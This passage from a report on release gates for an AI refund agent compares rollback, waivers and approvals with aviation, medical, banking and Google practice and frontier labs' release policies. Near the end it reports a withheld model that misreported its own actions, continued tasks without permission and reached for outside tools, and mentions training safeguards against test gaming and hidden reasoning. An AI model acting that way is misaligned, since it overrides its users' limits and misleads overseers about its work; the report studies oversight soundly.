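Changing the threshold affects every check, even though it is a single number. Suppose the shop raises the threshold to $1,000. The specification's sample amounts are $50, $150 and $900, so none of them would need approval. TLC would report a pass even for the faulty first draft of the refund tool, because the invariant covers only refunds above the threshold. The team has to choose new sample amounts as well as change the number.

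### Rollback, waivers and emergencies

Suppose version 2 goes live and pays some refunds twice. Anyone can switch off the refund tool, and the engineer on duty can then return to version 1 without new approval, as long as version 1 is still on the signed list of permitted bundles.

The shop has to keep that list up to date. The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, describes attacks in which a user installs an outdated and possibly vulnerable version because nothing identifies it as old. If the shop finds a serious fault in version 1, it should remove that bundle from the list. The list should also have an expiry date, so that an attacker can't keep showing the server an old copy.

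Version 1's behavioural test results may have expired by the time the shop needs to roll back. The gate can still allow the rollback, because an older bundle with outdated test results is probably safer than one known to pay twice, but the team should start rerunning the tests immediately. The team should also practise the rollback in staging, using a copy of the database that version 2 has written to, in case version 1 can't read the new records.

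A rollback doesn't help if the payment company changes its software and both versions stop working. The shop then needs an urgent fix. The model check, the tests of the written rule and the script of 65 attempted steps should take minutes at most, so they can all run before the release. The 3,000 test conversations can run afterwards under a waiver.

A waiver is a recorded decision to release without a particular check for a limited time. It should name the bundle's digest, the missing check, the reason, the person who accepted the risk and the expiry time. In Koch's scheme, the gate reports the result as "waived" instead of "passed". Deferring a problem doesn't permit a release. Nobody can waive the checks on identity, on the integrity of the records and the gate, or on whether the evidence matches the exact bundle.

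Existing tools support much of this. Enterprise Contract's *Policy Configuration* shows how to exclude a rule until a set date, and Enterprise Contract's *Volatile Configuration Warnings Package* describes warnings that begin, by default, 30 days before an exclusion ends. Konflux's *Conforma API Reference* describes a field that can limit an exclusion to one software image. Without that limit, a waiver for version 2 would also cover any later version released before the waiver expired. Kyverno's *Policy Exceptions* separates exceptions from the policy, so the finance manager could grant a waiver without anyone editing the refund rule.

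A waiver's expiry also has to affect software that is already running. As of 2024, Google's deployment gate checked running jobs at least once a day and notified the owners of any that broke the current policy, according to the company's *Binary Authorization for Borg*. A notification may be enough for a service its owners watch closely. But the shop should turn off the refund agent's refund tool if the waiver expires before the missing tests have passed.

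Google also lets developers override the gate in an emergency or if the gate breaks. The developer has to give a reason, which the system logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a similar "breakglass" feature, which marks the deployment in the audit log so that staff can review it later.

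Each override at the shop should create a review due the next working day, because a log entry alone may go unread. The reviewer runs the missing checks and decides whether to keep the fix or roll it back. The shop should also count its overrides. If one release in five uses the emergency route, either the ordinary route is too slow or people are using the emergency route for convenience.

### Changing the gate itself

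If version 2 fails its behavioural tests, its author might propose raising the permitted violation rate from 0.1% to 1%. The higher limit may be justified, but right after a failure is a bad time to decide. Koch proposes freezing the requirements once checking starts, so a new limit can apply to version 3 but not to version 2.

Google treats a change to a service's deployment policy as a code change that needs review, and it places tighter automated and manual controls on the systems that enforce the policy. Lees and Chuvakin recommend storing the policy, the list of authorities that can sign evidence, and the evidence itself in three separate cloud projects. With this separation, an engineer who can add test results can't also decide which results the gate requires.

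At the shop, an engineer other than the author should review every change to the gate, and the finance manager should also approve any change that affects the refund limit. The Update Framework lets a role require signatures from several keys, so with a two-out-of-three rule, one stolen key wouldn't be enough to replace the gate's policy. An administrator might still be able to switch the gate off, as the script at Bashi AI did for ten seconds, so an alert about any change to the gate's settings should go to someone outside the engineering team.

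The current gate should decide whether to release the new one. Before that, the team can run both on a saved set of cases, such as a valid bundle, an expired approval, an approval by the author, and a good test result attached to the wrong digest. Someone has to explain every case where their decisions differ. The new gate can also run beside the old one for a short time without blocking anything. Lees and Chuvakin say Google began this way but found that its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually starts enforcing the rules almost immediately.

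Exemptions need the same protection as the rules. Google exempts some work from human code review before deployment, notably iterative development of machine-learning code, and uses other controls instead. If authors could exempt their own changes without anyone else's approval, the exemption would become the easiest way to bypass the gate.

### What the gate costs

If the finance manager reviews 20 changes a week and spends 30 minutes on each, the gate takes ten hours of her time. At an assumed cost of $60 an hour, that is $600 a week. If one change in 50 has a serious fault that the automated checks missed, and she catches half of these, she would stop one serious fault every five weeks. Her reviews would then pay for themselves if such a fault costs more than $3,000 on average.

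Her review is easier to justify if she sees only the changes that affect her control. Based on Hossen's sample, that might be about one change in ten, or two a week. Her reviews would then take an hour and cost $60. If those two changes contained all the faults she would otherwise have caught, the break-even cost of a fault would fall to $300.

Testing may cost more than her time. Each run of the 3,000 test conversations costs $450, so repeating it for all 20 changes would cost $9,000 a week. If only five of the changes could affect the model's behaviour, testing only those would cost $2,250.

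The gate will also stop some sound releases. If each of the five requirements wrongly blocks 2% of sound changes, and these errors are independent, the gate will block about 9.6% of them, or roughly two of the 20. Adding requirements increases this share. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes separate gates for performance, legal compliance and environmental impact at every stage of an AI system's life, but Catapang has yet to test whether they work better than existing approaches.

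Computing the decision takes almost no time. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a gate that relies on RepoAudit, an AI tool that looks for bugs in code. The researchers saved the results of 80 RepoAudit runs, 40 with each of two OpenAI models, then changed the policy and timed how long their software took to produce a new verdict from the saved results. They had set a limit of five seconds beforehand.

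| Verdicts to update | Worker processes | Trials | Slowest time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Not stated | 3 policy changes in one run | 0.0011 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 | 30 | 1.62 seconds |
| 1,000 | 8 | 30 | 0.32 seconds |

In the trials with 1,000 verdicts, every verdict used a copy of the same evidence, and everything ran on one computer. The times leave out the RepoAudit runs and any time developers spend waiting, so they don't show how long a release would take. For instance, if the finance manager reads her requests once a day, a change will wait about 12 hours on average.

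The experiment also checked that the software didn't reuse old verdicts. A stricter policy changed "pass with exceptions" to "fail" without any new tests. When the researchers switched to the other OpenAI model, the software rejected the earlier evidence and returned "inconclusive". It also returns "inconclusive" if evidence doesn't arrive in time, and the organisation's policy then determines whether to block the change or allow it as a recorded exception. A change to a refund agent can usually wait, so the shop should block it.

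### Faults that every check misses

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If they all miss the same faults, the share is 10%, and the second and third checks add nothing. Out of 1,000 faulty changes, one would reach customers in the first case and 100 in the second.

If 1% of faults are invisible to all three checks and the checks miss other faults independently, about 1.1% of faults get past all three. Almost all of these are the invisible ones, so a fourth check of the same kind would hardly help.

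If the team limited the size of each refund the agent can issue, but the shop meant to limit the total refunded on each order, the model check, the tests of the written rule and the conformance check would all pass because they use the same mistaken rule. The finance manager could catch the mistake by adding up last month's refunds on each order.

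## Comparison with assurance in aviation, medicine, finance and software supply chains

Other industries have decades of experience deciding when to release software that can do harm. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and cars need a regulator's approval for much of their software, and banks answer to supervisors and auditors. This section compares their rules with the refund agent's gate on five points: what the developer must show, how rigour increases with the possible harm, who must be independent, what a change triggers, and who can refuse a release.

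### How aviation scales rigour with harm

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software since 2011, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the code meets its requirements and that tests cover all of them. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need a separate checker |
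| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, such as a change of route | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

In aviation, level A, the top of the scale, has only two more objectives than level B, but the number that need a separate checker rises by 12. Moving from level B to level A therefore mainly adds independent checking of the same kinds of evidence.

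The levels also differ in how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. At level B, tests must make every decision come out both ways. The refund rule allows payment if the amount is at most $100 or an employee approved exactly that amount, so two requests without approval would be enough, one for $50, which the tool pays, and one for $150, which it refuses. A faulty tool that refused every refund over $100, even with approval, would pass both tests. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. This adds a $150 request with a matching approval, which the faulty tool would wrongly refuse.

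Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the formula for clean runs, supporting that figure through testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. DO-178C instead relies on careful development and checking, and authorities don't ask developers to measure how often their software fails.

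The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three risk classes. Most devices in the lowest class need no FDA review before sale, while those in the highest usually need clinical evidence. The shop could likewise set the rigour of its gate according to what the agent can do. An agent that can pay out $100,000 should face more checks than one that can pay out $100, even if both use the same model.

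### Proof as certification evidence

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows mathematical analysis to replace some reviews and tests. The developer must use a notation with an exact meaning, justify every assumption, and choose a sound method, meaning one that never reports that a property holds when it might not. Airbus engineers reported in 2009, before DO-333 existed, that they had used proof instead of unit tests for some of the A380's software.

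TLC passed the refund design after a search that covered up to five refunds. To meet this standard, the team would also have to show that a sixth couldn't create a new way to fail. This is easy for the repaired design because its refunds don't affect each other. It would be harder if the shop limited the total refunded on each order.

DO-333 still calls for tests on the real hardware, since analysing a design can't show how the compiled program behaves on the machine. The shop's conformance check has the same purpose. Aviation practice therefore supports requiring both model checking and evidence from the running system.

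### Who counts as independent

Under DO-178C, a check is independent if someone other than the item's developer performs it. A colleague on the same team qualifies, and so can a tool. If nobody reviews the tool's output, the developer must first show that the tool is dependable enough for the job. That would be difficult to show for an AI reviewer that gives different answers on different runs. Quality assurance staff must also have the authority to make sure that problems get fixed.

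Banks ask for a similar combination when they check the statistical models behind decisions such as lending. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in force since April 2026, calls it "effective challenge". The people who question a model need the expertise to understand it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get it changed. The shop's finance manager has the standing and independence to refuse version 2, but she may not have the expertise to question its behavioural tests. She could ask an outside statistician to review them, as long as the statistician doesn't answer to version 2's author.

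The 2026 guidance is less strict about how validation is organised than the text it replaced. The 2011 version said that validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the result. The new version puts more weight on how rigorous the review is than on how the department is structured, though it still warns about conflicts of interest between developers and validators. This gives small banks more freedom but also makes weak arrangements easier to defend.

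Medicine has moved in a similar direction. Until February 2026, US quality rules for medical devices required every design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. The international standard that replaced them, ISO 13485, requires "other specialist personnel" but does not explicitly require this independence. The FDA's reviewers remain independent of the manufacturer.

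Financial reporting separates duties in two ways. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) requires companies listed in the US to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor also gives an opinion on those controls. For accounting software, auditors usually look for evidence that someone tested and approved each change and that developers can't put their own changes into production. If the shop were a listed company, its refund tool could fall under these controls because refunds reduce reported revenue.

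### Bank guidance and generative AI

A bank that ran the refund agent would get little direct help from the April guidance. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance does not cover the language model. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or economic theory, so it does not cover the $100 rule. The bank would have to use its general risk management to decide how to control both.

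Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank simply for ignoring it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. Under the guidance, models that affect larger sums or more important decisions should get more scrutiny, and validation generally comes before first use. In an urgent case, a bank may use a model before validating it if the bank limits its use or watches the results more closely, much like the shop's waivers. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adds that the guidance will mostly matter to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

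The OCC addressed part of the gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework that helps bank examiners assess generative and agentic systems. The title uses the US government's new name for artificial intelligence. Under the framework, controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, whatever the technology. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore present more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, the refund agent deserves attention because it can move money.

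Several parts of the framework resemble the gate:

- Approval: reviewers may need the expertise, time and authority to reject or halt an action, and large numbers of approvals can weaken their oversight, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.
- Changes: a single validation may not be enough for a system whose prompts or supplier can change. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that new permissions can alter the risk even if the model stays the same.
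- Conformance: a bank may state an agent's limits in terms it can test, and treat an action outside them as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

The last of these comes from another law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The firm suggests that a contract might let a customer-service agent answer questions about accounts but forbid it from issuing refunds. That would be safer than the shop's $100 limit, but the agent would lose its main use.

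The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It is good evidence of what examiners may ask, but it doesn't show that any bank has a release gate of this kind.

### Changes approved in advance

Medical device makers face a problem familiar to AI developers. They want to retrain their models often, but a significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which approves a class of future changes in advance. The FDA's final guidance, first issued in December 2024, recommends three parts:

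| Part of the plan | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker expects, such as retraining on images from a new scanner |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and procedure for each update |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together, and how the protocol controls the risks |

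Under the plan, the maker can release a retrained model without returning to the FDA, but only if the model meets every pass mark. A change outside the plan, such as a new medical use, generally needs a new submission.

The head of customer service could approve a similar plan for version 2's prompt. Engineers could then change the prompt's tone and greeting without asking her, but not its instructions about approvals. Each new prompt would have to pass 3,000 test conversations without a false promise. This would save her time, but every new prompt is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. The plan should also compare every prompt with the one she originally approved, because a permitted drop of one percentage point per release could add up to ten points after ten releases.

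Carmakers have a different kind of advance approval. Under UN Regulation 156, which the European Union, Japan and others apply, an authority certifies the manufacturer's system for managing software updates, for up to three years. The manufacturer then assesses and records the effect of each update. It has to go back to the authority only if an update affects something the authority approved, such as braking.

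The regulation also requires some of the protections the shop gets from signatures and rollback. Manufacturers must identify software versions, protect updates from tampering, and make sure a vehicle can return to the previous software version or a safe state if an over-the-air update fails. But much depends on the manufacturer's judgment about which updates matter. The shop reduces this risk by letting the finance manager control the list of files that need her approval.

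US auditing rules allow a practice called benchmarking, in which an auditor tests an automated control once and relies on the result in later years, provided that the program hasn't changed and the controls over software changes and access are effective. The rules suggest using compilation dates as evidence that the program hasn't changed. A digest of the program would be more reliable, since the bytes can change while the date stays the same.

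A dispute over the Boeing 737 MAX shows why it can matter whether safety evidence describes the final version. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis for the US regulator gave a limit of 0.6 degrees on how far one flight-control system could move the horizontal tail at a time, and that engineers had later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing said the regulator had considered the final settings. A release gate could use a digest to detect that a safety analysis describes an older version, but only if the gate is designed to recognise that a change can invalidate the analysis.

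### Who can refuse a release

Aviation authorities, the FDA and vehicle approval authorities can keep a product off the market. Their staff don't depend on the manufacturer for promotion, so they have more managerial independence than anyone inside the company. But they review far fewer releases than a software pipeline produces, and they rely on the manufacturer for most of their evidence.

In finance, the power to refuse a particular release usually stays inside the company. An auditor who finds a serious weakness in the controls can report it publicly, which gives managers a strong reason to fix it, but can't stop a deployment. A bank's validators can stop one only if the bank gives them that power. The shop is in much the same position. No regulator approves its refund agent before release, so the finance manager can block a release only as long as the owner respects the refusal.

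### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

The closest precedent in ordinary software is Google's deployment gate, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Borg, the system that runs Google's services, launches more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin. Google (2019) made BAB public and explained that it protects user data against insider risk, meaning employees who misuse their access and attackers who steal an employee's credentials.

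When someone submits a program, Borg's central controller asks BAB whether it meets the policy for that service. By default, the policy has three requirements:

1. Google can trace the program to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
2. The code comes from a specified place in the company's repository, which generally means that another engineer has reviewed it.
3. The deployment settings have gone through the same review.

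If the program passes, the controller gives it the cryptographic credentials it needs to identify itself to other services. If it fails, the controller doesn't start it, even if the employee who asked has permission to deploy. The shop could copy this by giving the refund tool its payment credentials only after the gate allows the release. A tool installed by another route would then be unable to pay refunds.

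At Google, each service has its own Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) policy, so the same program can face stricter rules where it handles private data. Services without sensitive data can have looser policies or, in some cases, turn BAB off. Google also admits it often lacks the same review controls over changes outside developers make to the open-source code it uses.

Google had an easier start than many companies would because most of its teams already shared one repository, one build system and a habit of code review. It started with volunteers, a few service owners who expected to benefit, before making anything mandatory. Later, it set up a team to manage the change and named an accountable owner in each product group. Lees and Chuvakin recommend enforcing proof of where software was built before adding other checks, and having a central team write broad policies that automatically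 cover new projects. A small company could follow the same order, starting with signatures and adding the slower checks later.

Google staff used to check SOX compliance by hand, with the help of another system. BAB automated many of these checks, which let the compliance team cover more services.

Compared with the gate for version 2, BAB is strong on signatures but lacks most of the other evidence:

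| Requirement | What BAB's default policy provides |
| --- | --- |
| Model-checked design | Nothing |
| Policy tests | No test results, though Google tests its code elsewhere in the pipeline |
| Conformance | A daily check that running programs still meet the deployment policy, but no check of their behaviour against a specification |
| Signed artifacts | Signed build records for code, and reviewed settings |
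| Independent approval | Review by another engineer and approval by the system's owners, who may belong to the author's team |

BAB could stop an employee from secretly installing a tool that sends refunds to a friend, but it would let through an honest mistake that the reviewer missed. It is also a weaker precedent for AI models than for the code around them, because Google exempts iterative machine-learning work from human review before deployment. Google describes BAB's benefits in general terms but gives no count of the bad deployments it has stopped. Its long use is therefore better evidence that such a gate is practical at scale than of how much harm it prevents.

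### Automated policy in place of human approval

Xiaofei Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI-26, 2026) proposes automating more of the approval decision. People approve changes in traditional assurance, but in Zhao's framework a written policy returns "go" or "no go". Zhao argues that a certification process lasting years can't keep up with teams that release new models every week or every day.

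The framework turns each piece of evidence into a record with six fields: the property, a description, the measurement method, the value, the context, and the supporting evidence, including the artifact's digest. Rules then combine the records. For example, a chatbot counts as "truthful" only if verified evidence covers both the accuracy of its documents and its ability to find the right ones. When one part changes, the software rechecks only the parts that depend on it.

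Zhao's case study is a chatbot that answers from 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 95%. Its operators add 2,000 documents from a source that is only 80% accurate, and the framework calculates the new accuracy as a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

The average is correct for the whole collection, but using it could make the policy give the wrong result. If all the new documents are about refunds and replace the old ones on that subject, a fifth of the chatbot's material on refunds may be wrong. A person who knew which documents had arrived would be more likely to notice the problem.

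A similar weakness affects Zhao's suggestion that a conservative policy might give two voting models the lower of their robustness scores. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, the pair would get 0.6. But if the system needs both models to be right and they fail on different inputs, it could succeed only 40% of the time.

The case study also includes a rollback that may not help. After release, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, above the 4% limit, so the system automatically restores the previous version. Zhao says the likely cause is that users have begun asking about topics the documents cover poorly, and the previous version would probably have the same gap. An engineer who investigated might add better documents instead, although a quick automatic rollback would be valuable if the new version were at fault.

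These examples are the best argument for human approval, because a person can question whether a measurement fits the situation, while a policy applies its rule regardless. But there is little evidence that approvers regularly notice such problems. DORA's surveys found no evidence that approval by outside committees reduced failed changes, and people who approve too many requests stop reading them. Zhao's single illustrative example doesn't settle this, because it doesn't compare automated decisions with human ones.

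The disagreement is also smaller than it appears from the paper's main comparison. In the discussion, Zhao proposes a signed expert review for judgments that are hard to reduce to a simple measurement. A policy could then require both a harmlessness score above 0.98 and an expert's approval after an ethical review, and send conflicting evidence to a person. The shop's gate is similar, since approval is one of its required checks.

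The FDA's advance plans offer a reasonable compromise. People approve the class of changes and the pass marks, and software checks each release against both. At the shop, this approach would work for correcting a spelling mistake but not for adding a new refund tool.

### Requirements that a trained model doesn't have

Certified software is a good comparison for the refund tool but a poor one for the language model. Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to its requirements. For the shop, the requirement for matching approval traces to one line of the written rule and to the test of a $100.01 refund. If a reviewer finds a line that no requirement explains, the developer has to justify or remove it.

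A language model's developer can write the requirement "never promise a refund that nobody has approved", but nobody can point to the weights that implement it. Many other requirements don't exist in a testable form, because nobody has written down the right reply to every customer. Training examples partly take their place, but they show what good replies look like and don't define the limits of what is acceptable.

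Aviation's measures of test coverage also mean much less for language models. The program that runs a model mostly repeats the same arithmetic, so a few prompts might run nearly every line of its code, and a developer could report excellent coverage after testing almost none of the model's behaviour. Choosing which tests to repeat after a change is harder too. In traceable code, an engineer can work out which requirements a change affects and rerun their tests, but retraining can alter every weight at once.

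SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examined why developers can't reliably use existing aviation standards for AI. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019 and have been writing a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. An undated report, Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification*, says the committee had finished the seventh draft and opened it for comments. Neither source confirms that the final standard has been published.

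Some supporting work will take longer. A 2025 EUROCAE list gave a June 2027 target for analyzing the standard's gaps on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Developers use this method on language models, so even the finished standard may not cover part of how the refund agent's model was trained.

### The five questions side by side

| System | What the developer must show | How rigour scales with harm | Who must be independent | What a change triggers | Who can refuse |
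| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund agent's gate | Five kinds of evidence about one bundle | Stricter violation limits need more tests, and control owners review changes to their safeguards | Approvers who wrote no part of the bundle | A new signature and every check the change could affect | The control owner |
| Aircraft software | Up to 71 objectives, with traceable requirements | Five levels | A separate checker for up to 30 objectives | Analysis of the effects, then repeated checks | The aviation authority |
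| Medical devices | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use | Three device classes | The FDA's reviewers | A new submission if the change is significant and no approved plan covers it | The FDA |
| Banks' statistical models | Sound design and acceptable results | The sums and decisions that depend on the model | Reviewers with enough independence to be objective | Validation suited to the change | The bank |
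| Financial reporting | Effective controls | The risk of a serious error in the accounts | The outside auditor, and staff other than the developer | Testing and approval | The company |
| Vehicle updates | Safe, protected and identifiable updates | Whether an update affects approved functions | The approval authority | A recorded assessment, and new approval if approved functions change | The approval authority |
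| Google's BAB | Reviewed code and settings, with a signed build record | Whether the service handles sensitive data | An engineer other than the author | Review, a new build and a check before deployment | The reviewer, the system's owners or the automated check |

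## How frontier AI developers approve releases

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, mostly keep the power to refuse a release inside the company, as banks do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on when a model is safe enough to release. These policies deal mainly with severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, so they are much broader than the shop's rule about refunds. We can still compare them with the shop's gate by asking who can refuse a release, on what evidence, and who oversees the decision.

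### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

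OpenAI collects the evidence in two reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own safety leaders, reviews both and judges the remaining risk. It can recommend deployment, further testing or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the board committee could delay a release over safety concerns.

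Leadership can overrule the SAG, so its review is advisory rather than an effective gate. The shop's finance manager has more power over version 2 than the SAG has over a new OpenAI model. In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the SAG's leadership rotates in one-year terms. OpenAI said this balances continuity with fresh perspectives, but a chair who serves one year may have less time to build the standing to oppose a launch.

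OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, adds detail about the evidence. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. It treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may find ways to get more out of the model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. The shop takes a similarly cautious approach at its gate when evidence is missing.

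The final decision about a threshold is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so an outsider couldn't recompute it the way the shop's server can check the gate's predicate. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and ensure that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But OpenAI would be making this decision when competitive pressure is strongest, which is a bad time to reconsider a safety requirement.

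### Reviews before training and internal use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a test just before public release comes too late. Employees could misuse a model, the model could act against its developer's intentions, and thieves could steal the weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage:

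| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring, with no live internet access during frontier training |
| Internal deployment | Employees doing practical work | More reliance on the model's alignment (how well it acts as people intend) and on controls around it |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment and controls, with monitoring in most settings |

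The internal stage matters because employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post. The post says that the SAG "may" review OpenAI's decisions, so the committee might not see every one. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. This helps after something has gone wrong, but like switching off the refund tool, it can't undo what the model has already done.

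In September 2026, OpenAI published separate guidelines for reinforcement learning that call for a safety case before a run starts. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI already prepares one before certain runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

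The approval rule for training runs is stricter than the one for releases. Several senior managers review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for any incident response, and their performance reviews should reflect this. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

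The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the evidence and controls:

- People and AI agents review the training data, and graders penalise models that exploit the test environment.
- Developers measure how often the model recognises a test and set limits that block the run.
- Automated graders can't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions there.
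- Write-once storage keeps records of what the agents did.

Individual vetoes improve on advice that leadership can reject, but two of the three named veto holders are on the research side and may want the run to go ahead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes don't all sit at one level of management. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

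### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) says in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had planned an October launch and expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

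Internal tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to carry on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was, however, less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. A release gate that averaged all the test scores might have let the gain in persistence offset the loss in honesty.

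Like the shop, OpenAI could enforce some limits with written rules, such as which services Codex may contact. But it can't write an exact rule for the scope of every task a user might set, so it has to rely more on behavioural tests.

Neither fault falls within the three areas that OpenAI tracked under its Preparedness Framework in 2025, so the refusal probably rested on a separate standard for alignment. OpenAI's public explanation gives no failure rate or pass mark, so it's impossible to tell how far the model fell short. The news reports quote Jain but don't establish who made the final decision, or whether the SAG or the board's committee took part.

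The case shows that OpenAI will withhold a model shortly before a planned launch. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a recent model and the refusal probably hurt OpenAI less than it otherwise would have. One refusal also can't show how often leadership accepts the SAG's advice. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, and those models will need new tests.

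### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks from its models and the protections against them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Another company's progress can therefore weaken Anthropic's reason to stop, as it can under OpenAI's clause about competitors.

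Under the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on deployment. They told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors, what they had decided. The officer has a specific duty to consider safety, but the chief executive is also responsible for Anthropic's commercial success.

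The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic recently postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The company also moved the start of its next large training run from November to January at the earliest, to improve safeguards, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. These decisions show that Anthropic can refuse to proceed at all three stages, but Anthropic itself judges when the safeguards are good enough.

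Google DeepMind tests whether its models have reached the levels of dangerous capability set in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before external launch, and an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

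### Outside evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has pledged to bring in independent evaluators to check its work. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to give evaluators "employee-like access" so they can verify that the companies follow their own safety practices. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

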